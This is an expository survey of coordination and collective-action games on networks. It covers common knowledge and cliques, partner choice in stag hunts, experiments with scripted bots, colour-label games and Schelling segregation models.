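A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the square, everyone knows that at least three people are willing, but Ana doesn't know that Ben knows it. In the triangle, the same fact is common knowledge, because each member hears directly from the other two and knows that they do too. For the same reason, the members of any clique, a subgroup in which everyone is linked to everyone else, have common knowledge of their willingness.

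Chwe also asked which networks get everyone to join but would fail to do so if any link were removed. According to De Jaegher's *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (2009), the answer is hierarchies of cliques. The lecture notes *Play on networks 3* (2005) illustrate this with two people who each need two participants, including themselves, and two who each need four. The first pair hear from each other and join, without needing to hear from the second pair. The second pair hear from each other and from both members of the first pair, so they know that all four will join.

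Cliques also matter when people act one after another and can see their neighbours' actions. *Coordination structures* shows that a large enough clique then prevents coordination failure. It also shows that, if everyone has the same preferences, no other structure guarantees this for all payoffs and orders of moves.

Common knowledge makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. If each member of the triangle expects the other two to stay at home, staying at home is still a best response. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) assumes that people reach the equilibrium with the most participation.

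The square's failure also depends on how much certainty people require. Suppose that anyone who joins loses 1 if too few people join, and that each person in the square joins if both neighbours are willing. If Carl is willing, all four join and Ana gains 1. If he isn't, she is alone and loses 1. She should join if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to be willing. In the 2000 model, a network is sufficient only if everyone can join in equilibrium whatever their prior beliefs about one another. The square fails that test, but all four could still join if they were optimistic enough about one another's willingness.

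### Close friends and distant contacts

In *Rational Ritual* (2003), Chwe uses this argument to explain a finding about Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Volunteers were more likely to take part if they had a strong link to another potential participant, but weak links made no difference. Close friends tend to have friends in common, so their willingness to go could become common knowledge among them. Close friends may also have more influence on each other. To separate the two explanations, Chwe suggests asking people whether the friends who took part knew one another.

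In Chwe's 1999 simulations, strong links were better for participation when thresholds were low, and weak links were better when thresholds were high. People in this model learn about others one link further away in each period. A low threshold requires only two or three participants, which a small clique of strong links quickly supplies. A high threshold requires knowing about many people, and weak links reach them sooner because they span longer distances in the network.

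Reich (2026), in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. She keeps Morris's thresholds for adopting a technology but lets some groups decide to adopt together. For example, a network might consist of two fully linked groups of four, where each member has one neighbour in the other group and only the left group can decide jointly. The left group adopts whether the threshold is 3/10 or 7/10, because 3/4 of each member's links are inside the group. The right group never adopts, because only 1/4 of each member's links are to adopters.

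If we halve the strength of one link inside each group and add two half-strength links between the groups, the left group still adopts at a threshold of 3/10, and the technology now spreads to everyone on the right. At 7/10, nobody adopts, because two members of the left group have only 5/8 of their links inside it. Groups with mostly internal links therefore help a technology spread when agents adopt only if many of their contacts do, but hinder it when a few contacts are enough.

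The two results are compatible because Chwe's thresholds are numbers of people, while Reich's are shares of an agent's contacts. A clique too small to meet a high threshold in Chwe's model can still easily make up a large share of each member's contacts. Reich also specifies in advance which groups can decide together, whereas in Chwe's model this follows from who talks to whom.

### Posting on a shared wall

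Online, people can learn about one another without being directly linked. In *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (2014), Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues assume that people post their willingness to join on their friends' Facebook walls, where the wall owner's friends can all read it. Each person therefore learns the willingness of everyone up to two links away, but doesn't know the shape of the whole network.

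The square now succeeds because Ana and Carl read each other's posts on Ben's wall, and Ben and Dina read each other's on Ana's. Common knowledge now requires only that the group divide into two sides, with everyone on one side linked to everyone on the other, so the group need not be a clique. A star of any size meets this condition, because everyone posts on the wall of the person at the centre and reads the others' posts there.

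A physical space can work the same way. At Stateville prison in Illinois, the cells surrounded a central guard tower, so every prisoner could see when the guard's back was turned. Chwe points out that if prisoners visibly took over such a tower, each would know that the others had seen it too.

Even with walls, there are groups in which nobody joins. Suppose five people form a ring and each needs four participants. Everyone can read all five people's posts, but no one can see whether the two people opposite them are linked. So no one knows what those two know, and nobody joins. If the five links instead form a triangle with one extra person attached to each of two corners, everyone joins, because each of those two corners has a wall shared by four people.

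People can also draw conclusions from what others do. In the kite without walls, Dina could join a day later if she saw Carl protesting and knew that he needed three participants. Carl would not have gone unless he was sure of at least three, so Dina can be sure as well. Korkmaz and colleagues prove that in their model, walls let everyone join even if each person's threshold is one more than the largest number of neighbours that anyone has. Nobody could join at that threshold under a rule that counts participating neighbours. With walls, the best-connected person and their neighbours are just numerous enough to start together, and everyone else then joins by inference, as Dina does.

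A simulation of the model covered a network of 43,953 Facebook users, each with a threshold of nine. When everyone was active in every period, about 80 percent joined in the first period. Under a rule that counted participating neighbours, participation hardly spread, even when 30 percent of users started as participants.

Participation spread faster in Chwe's model than in the Facebook model when few people were active at a time. With 5 percent active in each period, 60 percent had joined by period 20, compared with 28 percent in the Facebook model. On a high-school contact network with 20 percent active, the figures were 97 percent and less than 5 percent. The main reason is that information in Chwe's model travels one link further in every period, so people soon know almost everyone's willingness. The simulations compare assumptions, and none of their thresholds came from real protesters.

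### One person and four bots

In *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018) tested Chwe's theory with 165 people recruited online. Each played in groups of five, without knowing that the other four members were bots. Each group was connected as a clique, a circle or a star. Staying out paid 50 units. Joining paid 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. Low-threshold players needed at least one other player to join, and high-threshold players needed at least three.

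Some players saw the whole network and everyone's threshold, while others saw only their own links and their neighbours' thresholds. In half the conditions, players could also tell their neighbours whether they would participate. Each player made 22 or 32 separate decisions without learning the results, and one decision chosen at random determined their pay.

The bots followed the theory and sent truthful messages. In a clique whose members could see the whole network, all bots joined. Everywhere else, a bot joined only if both it and at least one of its neighbours had a low threshold. The clique is a sharp test of the theory, which predicts that a high-threshold player will always join if they can see the whole network and always stay out if they can see only their own links. A player who sees only their own links knows the other four players' thresholds but can't tell whether those players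 are linked to each other, so being in the clique looks the same as being at the centre of a star.

| Player in a clique, without messages | Predicted to join | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, all neighbours high, sees own links | 0% | 86% |
| Low threshold, sees whole network | 100% | 79–95% |
| High threshold, sees own links | 0% | 59–79% |
| High threshold, sees whole network | 100% | 61–79% |

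High-threshold players joined about equally often whether or not they could see the whole network, although the predictions for the two cases were opposite. Without messages, they gave no sign of working out what their neighbours knew about one another.

Messages brought choices much closer to the theory's predictions. Among low-threshold players who saw only their own links and had no low-threshold neighbours, participation fell from 86 to 18 percent. When low-threshold players could see the whole clique, their participation rose to between 98 and 100 percent. When all five members had high thresholds, messages reduced participation in the circle and the star but increased it in the clique when players could see the whole network.

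Korkmaz and colleagues conclude that communication worked by creating common knowledge. A simpler explanation is that players believed what they read. A player in a clique or at the centre of a star received truthful messages from all four other members and only had to count those who said they would join, without reasoning about what the others knew.

### What the bots isolate and remove

The bots always followed the same rules, so differences between conditions could not come from some participants having more cautious or confused partners than others. Participants responded to the network, the thresholds and the messages. But using bots also left out how people form a group together. No participant had to convince another person, doubt a promise or respond to someone else's mistake, and a person's decision to join could not bring anyone else in.

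The bots also affect which choices count as mistakes. Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the high participation without messages to an "irrational" belief that others would join. That belief was too optimistic about the bots, but it might have been right about other participants. With these payoffs, joining is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one third. Suppose the other four players had been people who each joined independently 59 percent of the time, the lowest rate among high-threshold players in the clique. At least three of them would have joined about 46 percent of the time, and joining would have paid about 69 units on average instead of 50.

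Korkmaz and colleagues then used the results from cliques without messages to simulate two school networks with 769 and 2,448 students. Although high-threshold players often failed to join when the theory predicted they would, participation in the simulations was close to what the theory predicted. Many students belonged to several cliques, and each clique gave them another chance to join. Someone with a 64 percent chance of joining in one clique has about an 87 percent chance with two and 95 percent with three. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but a person reluctant to protest with one set of friends may well be reluctant with the next.

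### How people reason about what others know

The results of a larger experiment with bots also departed from the theory. In *A Successive Analysis of Online Networked Common Knowledge Experiments*, He, Liu and colleagues analysed 4,050 decisions by 270 people and found that seeing the whole network had no significant overall effect on earnings. In cliques without messages, earnings fell as the number of high-threshold members rose from none to four, then rose again when all five had high thresholds, although the theory makes the same prediction for four as for five. There was no such dip in cliques with messages.

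When the situation makes the difference plain, people do distinguish common knowledge from merely shared knowledge. In experiments with stag-hunt payoffs, reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, 2014), people were most likely to risk working together when the opportunity was common knowledge. Thomas concludes that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category, which would spare them from working through "I know that you know" level by level. But participants did not have to infer who knew what from a diagram of links.

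Complete common knowledge may not be necessary either. Korkmaz and colleagues cite six experiments by Devetag, Hosni and Sillari in which, under some conditions, people coordinated more often with only two levels of knowledge about one another than with common knowledge. In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (2022), Deutchman, Amir and colleagues propose that common knowledge helps by making people less uncertain about whether others will contribute. If so, anything that makes others' participation seem likely enough could help, including the optimism of the participants who played with bots.

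Messages between people are less dependable than messages from truthful bots. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, had people play one another on networks of eight. Two players earned 100 each if both cooperated, but a player who broke an agreement to cooperate earned 110 and left the other with nothing. Short messages stating an intended action hardly helped. With free chat, pairs reached the cooperative outcome more than 90 percent of the time, and less than 20 percent without it. This was a harder test than Chwe's game, where someone who stays at home gains nothing by misleading those who go. In real protests, people often have a reason to mislead others, because those who stay at home can share in the benefits if the protest succeeds.

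## Choosing partners as well as actions

On a fixed network, an agent whose neighbours play a different action can only switch or accept the mismatch. If agents can also cut links and make new ones, they can leave those neighbours for others. This can help a better convention spread, because the agents who adopt it can find one another, but it can also divide a population that would otherwise have settled on one action.

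### Who forms a link and who pays

In *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (Watts and Jackson, 2001), a link requires the consent of both agents, and each agent's payoff includes a deduction for every link it has. In each period, one randomly chosen pair reconsiders its link. They form a link if at least one gains and neither loses, and either can end an existing link alone. One randomly chosen agent then picks its best action against its current neighbours. Each of these decisions goes wrong with a small probability. The agents are short-sighted and judge a link by the actions the two of them took in the previous period.

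Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Network formation and social coordination*, let an agent form a link without asking the other, and the agent who forms it pays the whole cost. In their model, an agent can also change its action and its links at the same time. Watts and Jackson's agents change one or the other, as Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2014), in *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, point out. One of Staudigl and Weidenholzer's examples uses these payoffs:

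| | Other plays efficient | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays efficient** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent plays safe** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

With fixed neighbours, the efficient action has a threshold of 3/5, so the safe action is risk dominant.

### A cheap link and an expensive one

Suppose 101 agents may each link to any of the other 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only the agent who makes a link earns anything from it, a variant that Goyal and Vega-Redondo discuss.

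If a link costs 0.5, every link is worth making, since even a player who chooses the efficient action and links to someone playing safe earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Everyone therefore links to everyone else, and the freedom to choose partners changes nothing. When everyone plays safe, 60 agents must switch by mistake before the others have reason to follow. Switching from the efficient convention to the safe one takes only 40 mistakes, so the safe convention prevails in the long run.

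If a link costs 2.5, an efficient player no longer links to safe players, because it would lose 1.5 on each. A safe player still links to everyone, earning 1.5 from each safe partner and 0.5 from each efficient one. If *E* of the other 100 agents play the efficient action, then

efficient play earns 2.5*E*, and safe play earns 0.5*E* + 1.5(100 − *E*).

The efficient action is better once *E* is at least 43. Leaving the safe convention now takes 43 mistakes and leaving the efficient one takes 58, so the efficient convention prevails.

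With these payoffs, the long-run outcome switches from the safe convention to the efficient one when the cost of a link rises above 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. Above that cost, efficient players avoid safe ones and so escape the mismatches that made their action risky. But the higher cost doesn't leave agents better off. They earn a net 2.5 per link under the efficient convention when a link costs 2.5, compared with 3.5 under the safe convention when a link costs 0.5.

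Watts and Jackson's rules give a different answer for the same payoffs:

| Cost of a link | One side forms and pays | Both sides agree and both pay |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Between 1 and 2 | Safe | Either |
| Between 2 and 4 | Efficient | Either |

Under their rules, a new convention can grow one mistake at a time. Suppose a link costs 2.5, and everyone is linked and plays safe. If two agents switch to the efficient action by mistake, they lose 1.5 on every link to a safe player and cut those links, but they each earn 2.5 from the link between them. This pair can last until a third agent makes the same mistake and joins it. The safe convention can return in the same way, because efficient players cut their links to any pair that switches to safe. Neither change requires dozens of simultaneous mistakes, so the risk-dominant action loses its advantage.

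The network can therefore split into two fully linked groups, each playing a different action, with no links between them. This split would last forever if agents made no errors. But one mistake is enough to move an agent from one group to the other, and a run of such moves eventually empties one group. Starting a new group takes two mistakes close together, so as errors become rare, the population spends nearly all its time united on one of the two conventions.

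How quickly agents can replace their partners is a likelier reason for the two models' disagreement than the need for consent, since Goyal and Vega-Redondo report that their result also holds when both agents must propose a link. Staudigl and Weidenholzer consider agents who each have two free links and can replace only one of those links when they change their action. Everyone may be linked to the same two agents, and if those two switch actions by mistake, in either direction, everyone else follows. Both conventions therefore survive in the long run, even though an agent can still form a link without the other's consent. Watts and Jackson caution that their result might change if agents adjusted their links much more slowly than their actions.

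### When agents can keep only a few links

Most people have time for only a few partners. Suppose links are free, but each of the 101 agents can make only ten. Eight mistakes are now enough to move the population out of the safe convention. An agent who switches to the efficient action and links to the eight agents who made mistakes and two who play safe earns 8 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 42, compared with 40 from playing safe with ten safe partners. Leaving the efficient convention takes 93 mistakes, because an agent does better to keep playing the efficient action as long as at least eight others play it. Staudigl and Weidenholzer prove that if agents can link to at most half of the others, the efficient convention prevails at any link cost up to the payoff from matching on the safe action, which is 4 in this game.

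In Watts and Jackson's model, a limit on links per agent can split the network into small groups. Suppose six agents can have two links each, and a link is worth having only if both agents play A. They could form one ring of six or two separate triangles. If an agent on the ring switches to B by mistake, its two neighbours drop it and link to each other, leaving a ring of five. If the same mistake happens in a triangle, the other two agents are already linked to each other, and the agents in the second triangle have no free links. They therefore take the third agent back once it returns to A. Watts and Jackson prove that whenever the number of agents is divisible by three, separate triangles are the only arrangement that survives rare errors in the long run, so the population splits into groups even though everyone plays the same action.

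### Leaving a partner as an incentive

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021), in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, tested partner choice with 108 students at Maastricht University. The students played in 18 fixed groups of six for 30 rounds. Each student chose one action to use with all their partners and afterwards saw what each member of the group had chosen. In half the groups, everyone had to play with all five others. In the other half, students also proposed whom to play with, and a pair played only if both had proposed it.

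Two players earned 95 points each if both chose the efficient action and 75 each if both chose the safe one. If they differed, the efficient player earned 5 and the safe player 90. A pair that did not play earned nothing. With these payoffs, a player does better by choosing the efficient action only if all five others choose it. If four partners choose the efficient action and one chooses the safe one, the efficient action earns the player 4 × 95 + 5 = 385, while the safe action earns 4 × 90 + 75 = 435.

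| Outcome for a pair, all rounds | Everyone must play | Free choice of partners |
|---|---|---|
| Both efficient | 33% | 72% |
| Both safe | 54% | 12% |
| Different actions | 13% | 9% |
| Did not play | – | 7% |

In the first round, both players chose the efficient action in 33 percent of pairs in the fixed groups and 41 percent in the free ones, which is not a significant difference. Mismatches then became rarer in both, replaced mostly by coordination on the safe action in the fixed groups and on the efficient action in the free ones.

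The models above would have predicted safe play in both. Links cost nothing, and even the worst result of playing earned a player 5 points, so a short-sighted player should have proposed links to everyone, as in the cheap-link case. But some players gave up points to exclude others. Players who chose the efficient action stopped playing with a partner 23 percent of the time when that partner had chosen the safe action in the previous round, and almost never otherwise. Players who chose the safe action hardly ever excluded anyone.

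An efficient player who refused to play with a safe one gave up only 5 points, while the safe player lost 90. The player with four efficient partners and one safe one would earn 385 points by choosing the efficient action. Playing safe would earn 435 if nobody reacted, but only 75 if all four efficient partners refused to play. Excluded players could regain partners by switching to the efficient action, because the others still saw what they chose. When efficient players had not played with someone in the previous round, they proposed to that person in 72 percent of cases if the person had chosen the efficient action, and in 15 percent if not.

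Players who chose the safe action switched to the efficient one in the next round 51 percent of the time when a partner excluded them, compared with 16 percent when the partner did not. This comparison may overstate the effect of exclusion. Excluded players probably had more partners who chose the efficient action than other safe players did, which could have encouraged them to switch anyway. The comparison between fixed and free groups avoids this problem because Riedl and colleagues assigned people at random, but it includes only nine groups of each kind.

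In the last ten rounds, people who could choose their partners earned about 87 points per possible partner in each round, while people who could not earned about 80. The gain over what they would have earned if everyone had played safe was about 2.5 times as large with free choice of partners as without it. In the first ten rounds, people with free choice earned about 72 points, compared with 75 for the others, but this difference was not significant. About 13 percent of their pairs did not play in those rounds, compared with 2.5 percent in the last ten.

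### Partners for a shared goal

Finding a partner can also be the whole task. In *Human Matching Behavior in Social Networks*, Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues (2012) asked people on a network to form as many pairs as possible. Each person could propose to a neighbour or accept a proposal, which ended any pair they were already in. They could see only whether each neighbour was in a pair.

Suppose four people are linked in a line and the two in the middle pair up. The people at the ends then have no free neighbour, although two pairs were possible. Two pairs can form only if one of the middle people leaves a willing partner for the neighbour at the end, which frees the other to do the same. Once no two free people are neighbours, the group has at least half the maximum number of pairs, because each existing pair can block at most two others. Coviello and colleagues' model predicts that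 people reach this level quickly but may take an extremely long time to find the maximum, and their experimental results largely matched this prediction.

A shared goal can also give people a reason to seek out those who disagree. In a stag hunt, a like-minded partner earns a player points, but when the goal is to bring a divided network to a single colour, linking to someone who already agrees does little to help. This may be why the players in *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* avoided like-minded partners.

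### Bots that offer a way out

The 2020 experiment by Shirado and Christakis combined partner choice with a social dilemma. Participants played in 64 groups of 16, eight per condition. Each person started with links to about four others. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or defect, paying and giving nothing. After each round, the software picked 5 percent of all pairs and let one member of each make or break the link between them. That person saw what the other had just done and did not need the other's consent.

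In most conditions, each person also had a link to one bot. The bots that intervened in the network always cooperated, and they gave their human neighbours extra chances to change a link with another person. The conditions differed in which links the bots offered to change.

| What the bots offered | Cooperating at the start | Cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
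| To make a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 percent therefore comes from eight of the 64 groups. In two other conditions, the bots offered no changes to links and either always cooperated or played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the neighbour's last choice. Neither kind of bot did much to stop cooperation from declining.

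The bots that made random offers are the most useful comparison because they gave people just as many extra chances to change links as the bots that targeted defectors. Cooperation in groups with the random bots ended 32 percentage points higher than in groups without bots, so much of the benefit seems to come from letting people change partners more often. Targeting defectors added another 11 points, even though the groups with targeting bots happened to start with less cooperation.

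Cutting off a defector helps a cooperator immediately. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones pays 20 cents each round and receives 20. After cutting one defector, the cooperator pays 15 cents and still receives 20, while the defector loses 10. As cooperators clustered, they came to earn more than defectors. Offering everyone new links to cooperators had the opposite effect, because it gave defectors more people to exploit.

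The benefit persisted in groups that knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. In the last eight groups, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation. It cut its links with defectors and formed links with cooperators instead. It also offered each cooperating neighbour the chance to cut a link with a defector or, if they had no defecting neighbours, to add a link with another cooperator. Eventually, more than half of its interventions were introductions between cooperators. Introductions may have worked here because the bot made them only to cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated.

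Results about cooperation do not apply directly to coordination. In the public-goods game, a defector saves 5 cents per neighbour in every round, whatever the others do, so cooperation needs continuing pressure. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by leaving the efficient outcome once everyone has reached it, so players can stop excluding others. The students in Maastricht kept playing efficiently to the end, although they knew which round would be last.

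Partner choice could work against coordination when two conventions are about equally good. People who follow a different convention, unlike defectors, do not profit at their neighbours' expense. Bots that helped people cut links with anyone whose convention differed from theirs might split the network instead of bringing it to agreement. Shirado and Christakis did not test this, but they warn that bots which make networks more tightly knit could increase groupthink and echo chambers.

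### What exclusion costs

In both experiments, most of the links that people lost early came back. Nearly all the pairs in Maastricht were playing again by the last ten rounds. In the groups whose bots offered to cut links with defectors, the number of links fell at first but ended about the same as in groups without bots. People could regain partners by choosing an action that made the whole group better off. When people want different conventions, exclusion can last much longer.

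In Broere and colleagues' experiment, a match earns a person 10 points on their preferred colour and 8 on the other. Suppose 20 people with these payoffs, ten who prefer blue and ten who prefer yellow, can also choose their links, and each link takes 1 point from both people it joins. Once each group has settled on its own colour, a link between the groups earns nothing and still takes a point from each side, so people cut it. Everyone is left with nine partners and earns 9 × (10 − 1) = 81 points.

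If all 20 chose blue and linked to one another, those who prefer blue would earn 19 × 9 = 171 and those who prefer yellow would earn 19 × 7 = 133. Everyone would be better off, even those who prefer yellow, but nobody can bring this about alone. A member of the yellow camp who switched to blue and replaced all their partners at once would have ten blue neighbours and earn only 10 × 7 = 70.

Cutting the links between the camps also makes the division harder to undo. If all 20 people had to stay linked, one mistake could end the division. If one person in the yellow camp switched to blue, each of the other nine would have 11 blue neighbours and eight yellow ones, and would earn 88 points from blue but only 80 from yellow, before link costs. Once the camps have separated, the person who switches is the only blue neighbour the other nine have, and they gain by cutting that link too. They stay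 on yellow unless they can change colour and all their partners at once.

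## Choosing a group label or a place among like neighbours

Groups can also form without anyone choosing partners. Agents may stay where they are and choose a label, such as a phone company or a team, that some of their neighbours share. Or each agent may have a fixed type, such as a native language, and look for a place with more neighbours of that type. In both cases, the number of links between agents with the same label or type largely determines whether agents eventually stop switching or moving.

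### Choosing a label

*Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which each agent picks a colour and earns 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. Each agent has its own list of allowed colours, just as a customer can choose only among the phone companies that serve them. Unlike in the 3-and-2 game, a match is worth the same whatever the colour.

When one agent switches to a better colour, the number of same-colour links in the network rises by exactly that agent's gain, just as a total over all the links does in the 3-and-2 game. Each improving move raises this number by at least one, so a network with 50 links can have at most 50 such moves, whatever the lists and starting colours. When no improving moves remain, the network is in a Nash equilibrium.

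The proof needs links that work both ways. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, study networks where an agent may want to match someone who doesn't care about matching it. Suppose Ann wants to match Cal, Ben wants to match Ann, and Cal wants to match Ben. Ann starts on red and the other two on blue. Ben switches to red to match Ann, and then Ann switches to blue to match Cal, which leaves Ben as the only one on red. Cal then switches to red to match Ben, and Ben switches to blue to match Ann, which leaves Cal as the only one on red. They can go on forever, although they would have settled at once if Ann had switched to blue first. Some larger one-way networks have no Nash equilibrium. Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019), in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*, prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on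 every large network is unlikely.

### When several agents switch together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching alone, but a group may still gain by switching together, as one of Apt and de Keijzer's examples shows. Four central agents are all linked to one another, and each also has two followers. Each central agent can choose white or a colour of its own, while its followers can choose only that agent's own colour.

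If all four keep their own colours, each earns 2 from its followers. An agent that switches to white on its own earns nothing, and if three switch together, each still earns only 2. If all four switch, each earns 3, but their eight followers lose the only match they had, so the number of same-colour links falls from eight to six. A joint move can therefore benefit everyone who makes it and still leave the network as a whole worse off.

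The proof for single moves fails here because adding up the movers' gains counts every link between two movers twice. For a joint move,

change in same-colour links = sum of the movers' gains − increase in same-colour links among the movers.

The four agents gain 1 each, but six new same-colour links appear among them, so the total changes by 4 − 6 = −2. When two agents move together, their gains add up to at least 2 and there is at most one link between them, so the total still rises. Moves by single agents and pairs must therefore end. Three agents who are all linked to one another can gain 1 each and create three same-colour links among themselves. The total then stays the same, so it no longer rules out a cycle.

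Apt and colleagues found a game with ten players in which this happens. The game has four colours: red, blue, green and yellow. Six of the players each have a different pair of colours and may choose either colour in their pair. Two of these six are neighbours if their pairs share a colour. The other four players each have a fixed colour and one neighbour. The blue player is linked to the red-blue player, the green player to the blue-green player, the yellow player to the green-yellow player, and the red player to the yellow-red player.

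| | Red-blue | Blue-green | Green-yellow | Yellow-red | Red-green | Blue-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | green | yellow | red | red | yellow |
| Three switch to blue | blue | blue | yellow | red | red | blue |
| Three switch to green | blue | green | green | red | green | blue |
| Three switch to yellow | blue | green | yellow | yellow | green | yellow |
| Three switch to red | red | green | yellow | red | red | yellow |

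At each step, the three players who can use a colour all switch to it. One of them earned 2 in its old trio and earns 3 in the new one, because its follower is there too. The other two each go from 1 to 2. After four steps, everyone is back to their starting colour. Apt and colleagues prove that, whatever colours the players choose in this game, some group of up to three can gain by switching together.

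A strong equilibrium is a state that no group of players, whatever its size, can profitably leave. One exists whenever some colour is available to every player, since everyone who chooses it matches all their neighbours. One also exists if the game has only two colours. Players who switch together then all change to the other colour, so the same pairs among them match as before, and the number of same-colour links in the network rises by the sum of their gains. A strong equilibrium also exists if each connected part of the network has at most one loop.

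To check whether a state is safe against moves by single agents, it is enough to compare each agent's options. Checking whether it is safe against joint moves by groups of up to a given size can be difficult. Apt and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as proving that a network contains no clique of that size.

Players on a network can settle into a stable state with a low total payoff. Suppose everyone can choose either a private colour or a common one. If all of them stay on their private colours, they earn nothing, but no one gains by moving to the common colour alone, so a Nash equilibrium can lose the entire possible payoff. In a strong equilibrium, the players together earn at least half of the most they could. If only groups of up to *k* of the *n* players can move together, the best possible total can exceed the total in the worst stable state by a factor of between 2(*n*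 − 1)/(*k* − 1) − 1 and 2(*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1). With 21 players who can organise in groups of up to six, the factor is between seven and eight. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a few small, well-organised groups are not enough to guarantee a good result.

### When only the members of the group matter

In a hedonic game, agents divide into separate groups, and each agent cares only about who is in its own group. In one common version, an agent assigns a value to every other agent and judges a group by the sum of its members' values. The label game is a special case in which neighbours are worth 1 and strangers 0, and large negative values represent the limits on which labels an agent may use. Without such limits, putting everyone in one group would be best for all. Other hedonic games use the average value instead of the sum, so strangers make a group less attractive by lowering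 the average.

Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, consider agents of several types who care about the mix of types in their group. Suppose one club has three reds and one blue, another has three blues and one red, and everyone wants to be among their own type. The lone red makes up a quarter of its club. If it moves to the other club, reds will make up four fifths of that club.

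Alimi and colleagues show that such moves must stop by counting, in effect, the colour sequences that each club's members could form by standing in a line. The odd one out can stand in any of four positions, so each club has four sequences, and the product for the two clubs is 16. After the red agent moves, one club has five possible sequences and the other has one, so the product is 5. The move multiplies the product by 5/16, which is the share of the mover's type in its old club, 1/4, divided by its share in the new one, 4/5. The same relation holds for every move, so the product falls whenever an agent moves to a club where its type has a larger share, and it cannot fall forever. The number of sequences rises from one in a uniform group to many in a mixed group, so the logarithm of the product is close to a sum of entropies, the usual measure of how mixed something is.

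If agents prefer the other type, each move raises the product instead, and the moves must again stop. In an older puzzle, bakers want to be near millers and millers near bakers. Earlier work proved that a stable outcome exists when only the bakers are limited to certain locations. The new proof also covers the case where both groups are limited, which had been an open problem.

Hedonic games connect the choice of a label with the choice of a place. A group with a fixed number of seats is like a clique, a set of places all linked to one another, so two agents who swap groups are swapping places on a network of separate cliques. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) applies this correspondence to agents who differ by degree, as people do in age or political opinion, and who want to be close to the others in their group. Swaps between groups always end, whether agents care about the average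 distance to the others or only the distance to the farthest member.

### Schelling's coins

On most networks of places, neighbourhoods overlap. A house can be next door to two others that are not next door to each other, so one move changes the surroundings of several people in different ways. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this case in 1969 and 1971. *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (2019) describes how he represented two types of resident with two types of coin on graph paper. An agent is content if at least a share *τ* of its neighbours are of its own type. Discontent agents move to a random empty place or swap with a random discontent agent of the other type.

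Schelling found that coins starting from a random mixture separated into large areas of one type. Separation is unsurprising if agents insist on being in the majority, but it also happened when *τ* was one half or less, so that every agent would have been content in an evenly mixed neighbourhood.

Discontent agents who swap places tend to end up with more neighbours of their own type than they need. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and wants at least two of their own type. A red agent with one red neighbour swaps with a blue agent, elsewhere on the grid, who has one blue neighbour. Each now has three neighbours of its own type, because a place with too few blue neighbours for a blue agent has mostly red ones, and vice versa. The number of links between red and blue around the two places falls from six to two. The red agent's former red neighbour now has one fewer red neighbour, so it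 may become discontent and move next.

In *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018) had agents move only when moving makes them better off, rather than at random. Their simulations with 5,000 agents of each type and *τ* = ½ still ended in clearly separated areas.

More tolerance can make these areas larger. Chauhan and colleagues recount proofs for versions of the model in which agents count everyone within distance *w* as a neighbour. On a ring, the average size of a uniform area grows as a power of *w* when *τ* = ½, but exponentially in *w* when *τ* is lower, between about 0.35 and 0.5. A likely reason is that fewer agents are discontent at the start, so each uniform patch can spread further before it meets another.

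How much this explains about real cities is less certain. Elkind, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Schelling Games on Graphs*, begin with Detroit, whose population was 83 percent African American in 2015, and call residents' own choices the leading cause of such segregation in the developed world. The model shows that mild preferences would be enough to separate a city, but it cannot establish that residents' choices are the leading cause, because house prices, lending rules and past discrimination could lead to the same result.

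### Swaps that both agents accept

In a swap game, every place is occupied and two agents exchange places only if both gain. Six agents sit around a ring in the order

red, red, blue, red, blue, blue.

The third agent is blue and has two red neighbours, while the fourth is red and has two blue ones. If they swap, the order becomes

red, red, red, blue, blue, blue.

Each of the two agents now has one neighbour of its own colour instead of none. The number of same-colour links has risen from two to four, and no two agents can both gain from a further swap. Agents who choose labels could have turned the whole ring red. Swaps never change the number of agents of each type, so two groups must remain and only the border between them can shrink.

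The calculation is similar on any network where each place has the same number of neighbours, *d*. Suppose a red agent has *r* red neighbours, and a blue agent elsewhere has *b* blue ones. The red agent would have *d* − *b* red neighbours in the blue agent's place, and the blue agent would have *d* − *r* blue neighbours in the red agent's place. Each therefore gains from swapping exactly when *r* + *b* < *d*. Such a swap raises the number of same-colour links by 2(*d* − *r* − *b*), which is positive, so the swapping must eventually stop. If the two agents are neighbours, as on the ring, they remain neighbours after the swap, so *d* − 1 replaces *d* in both formulas.

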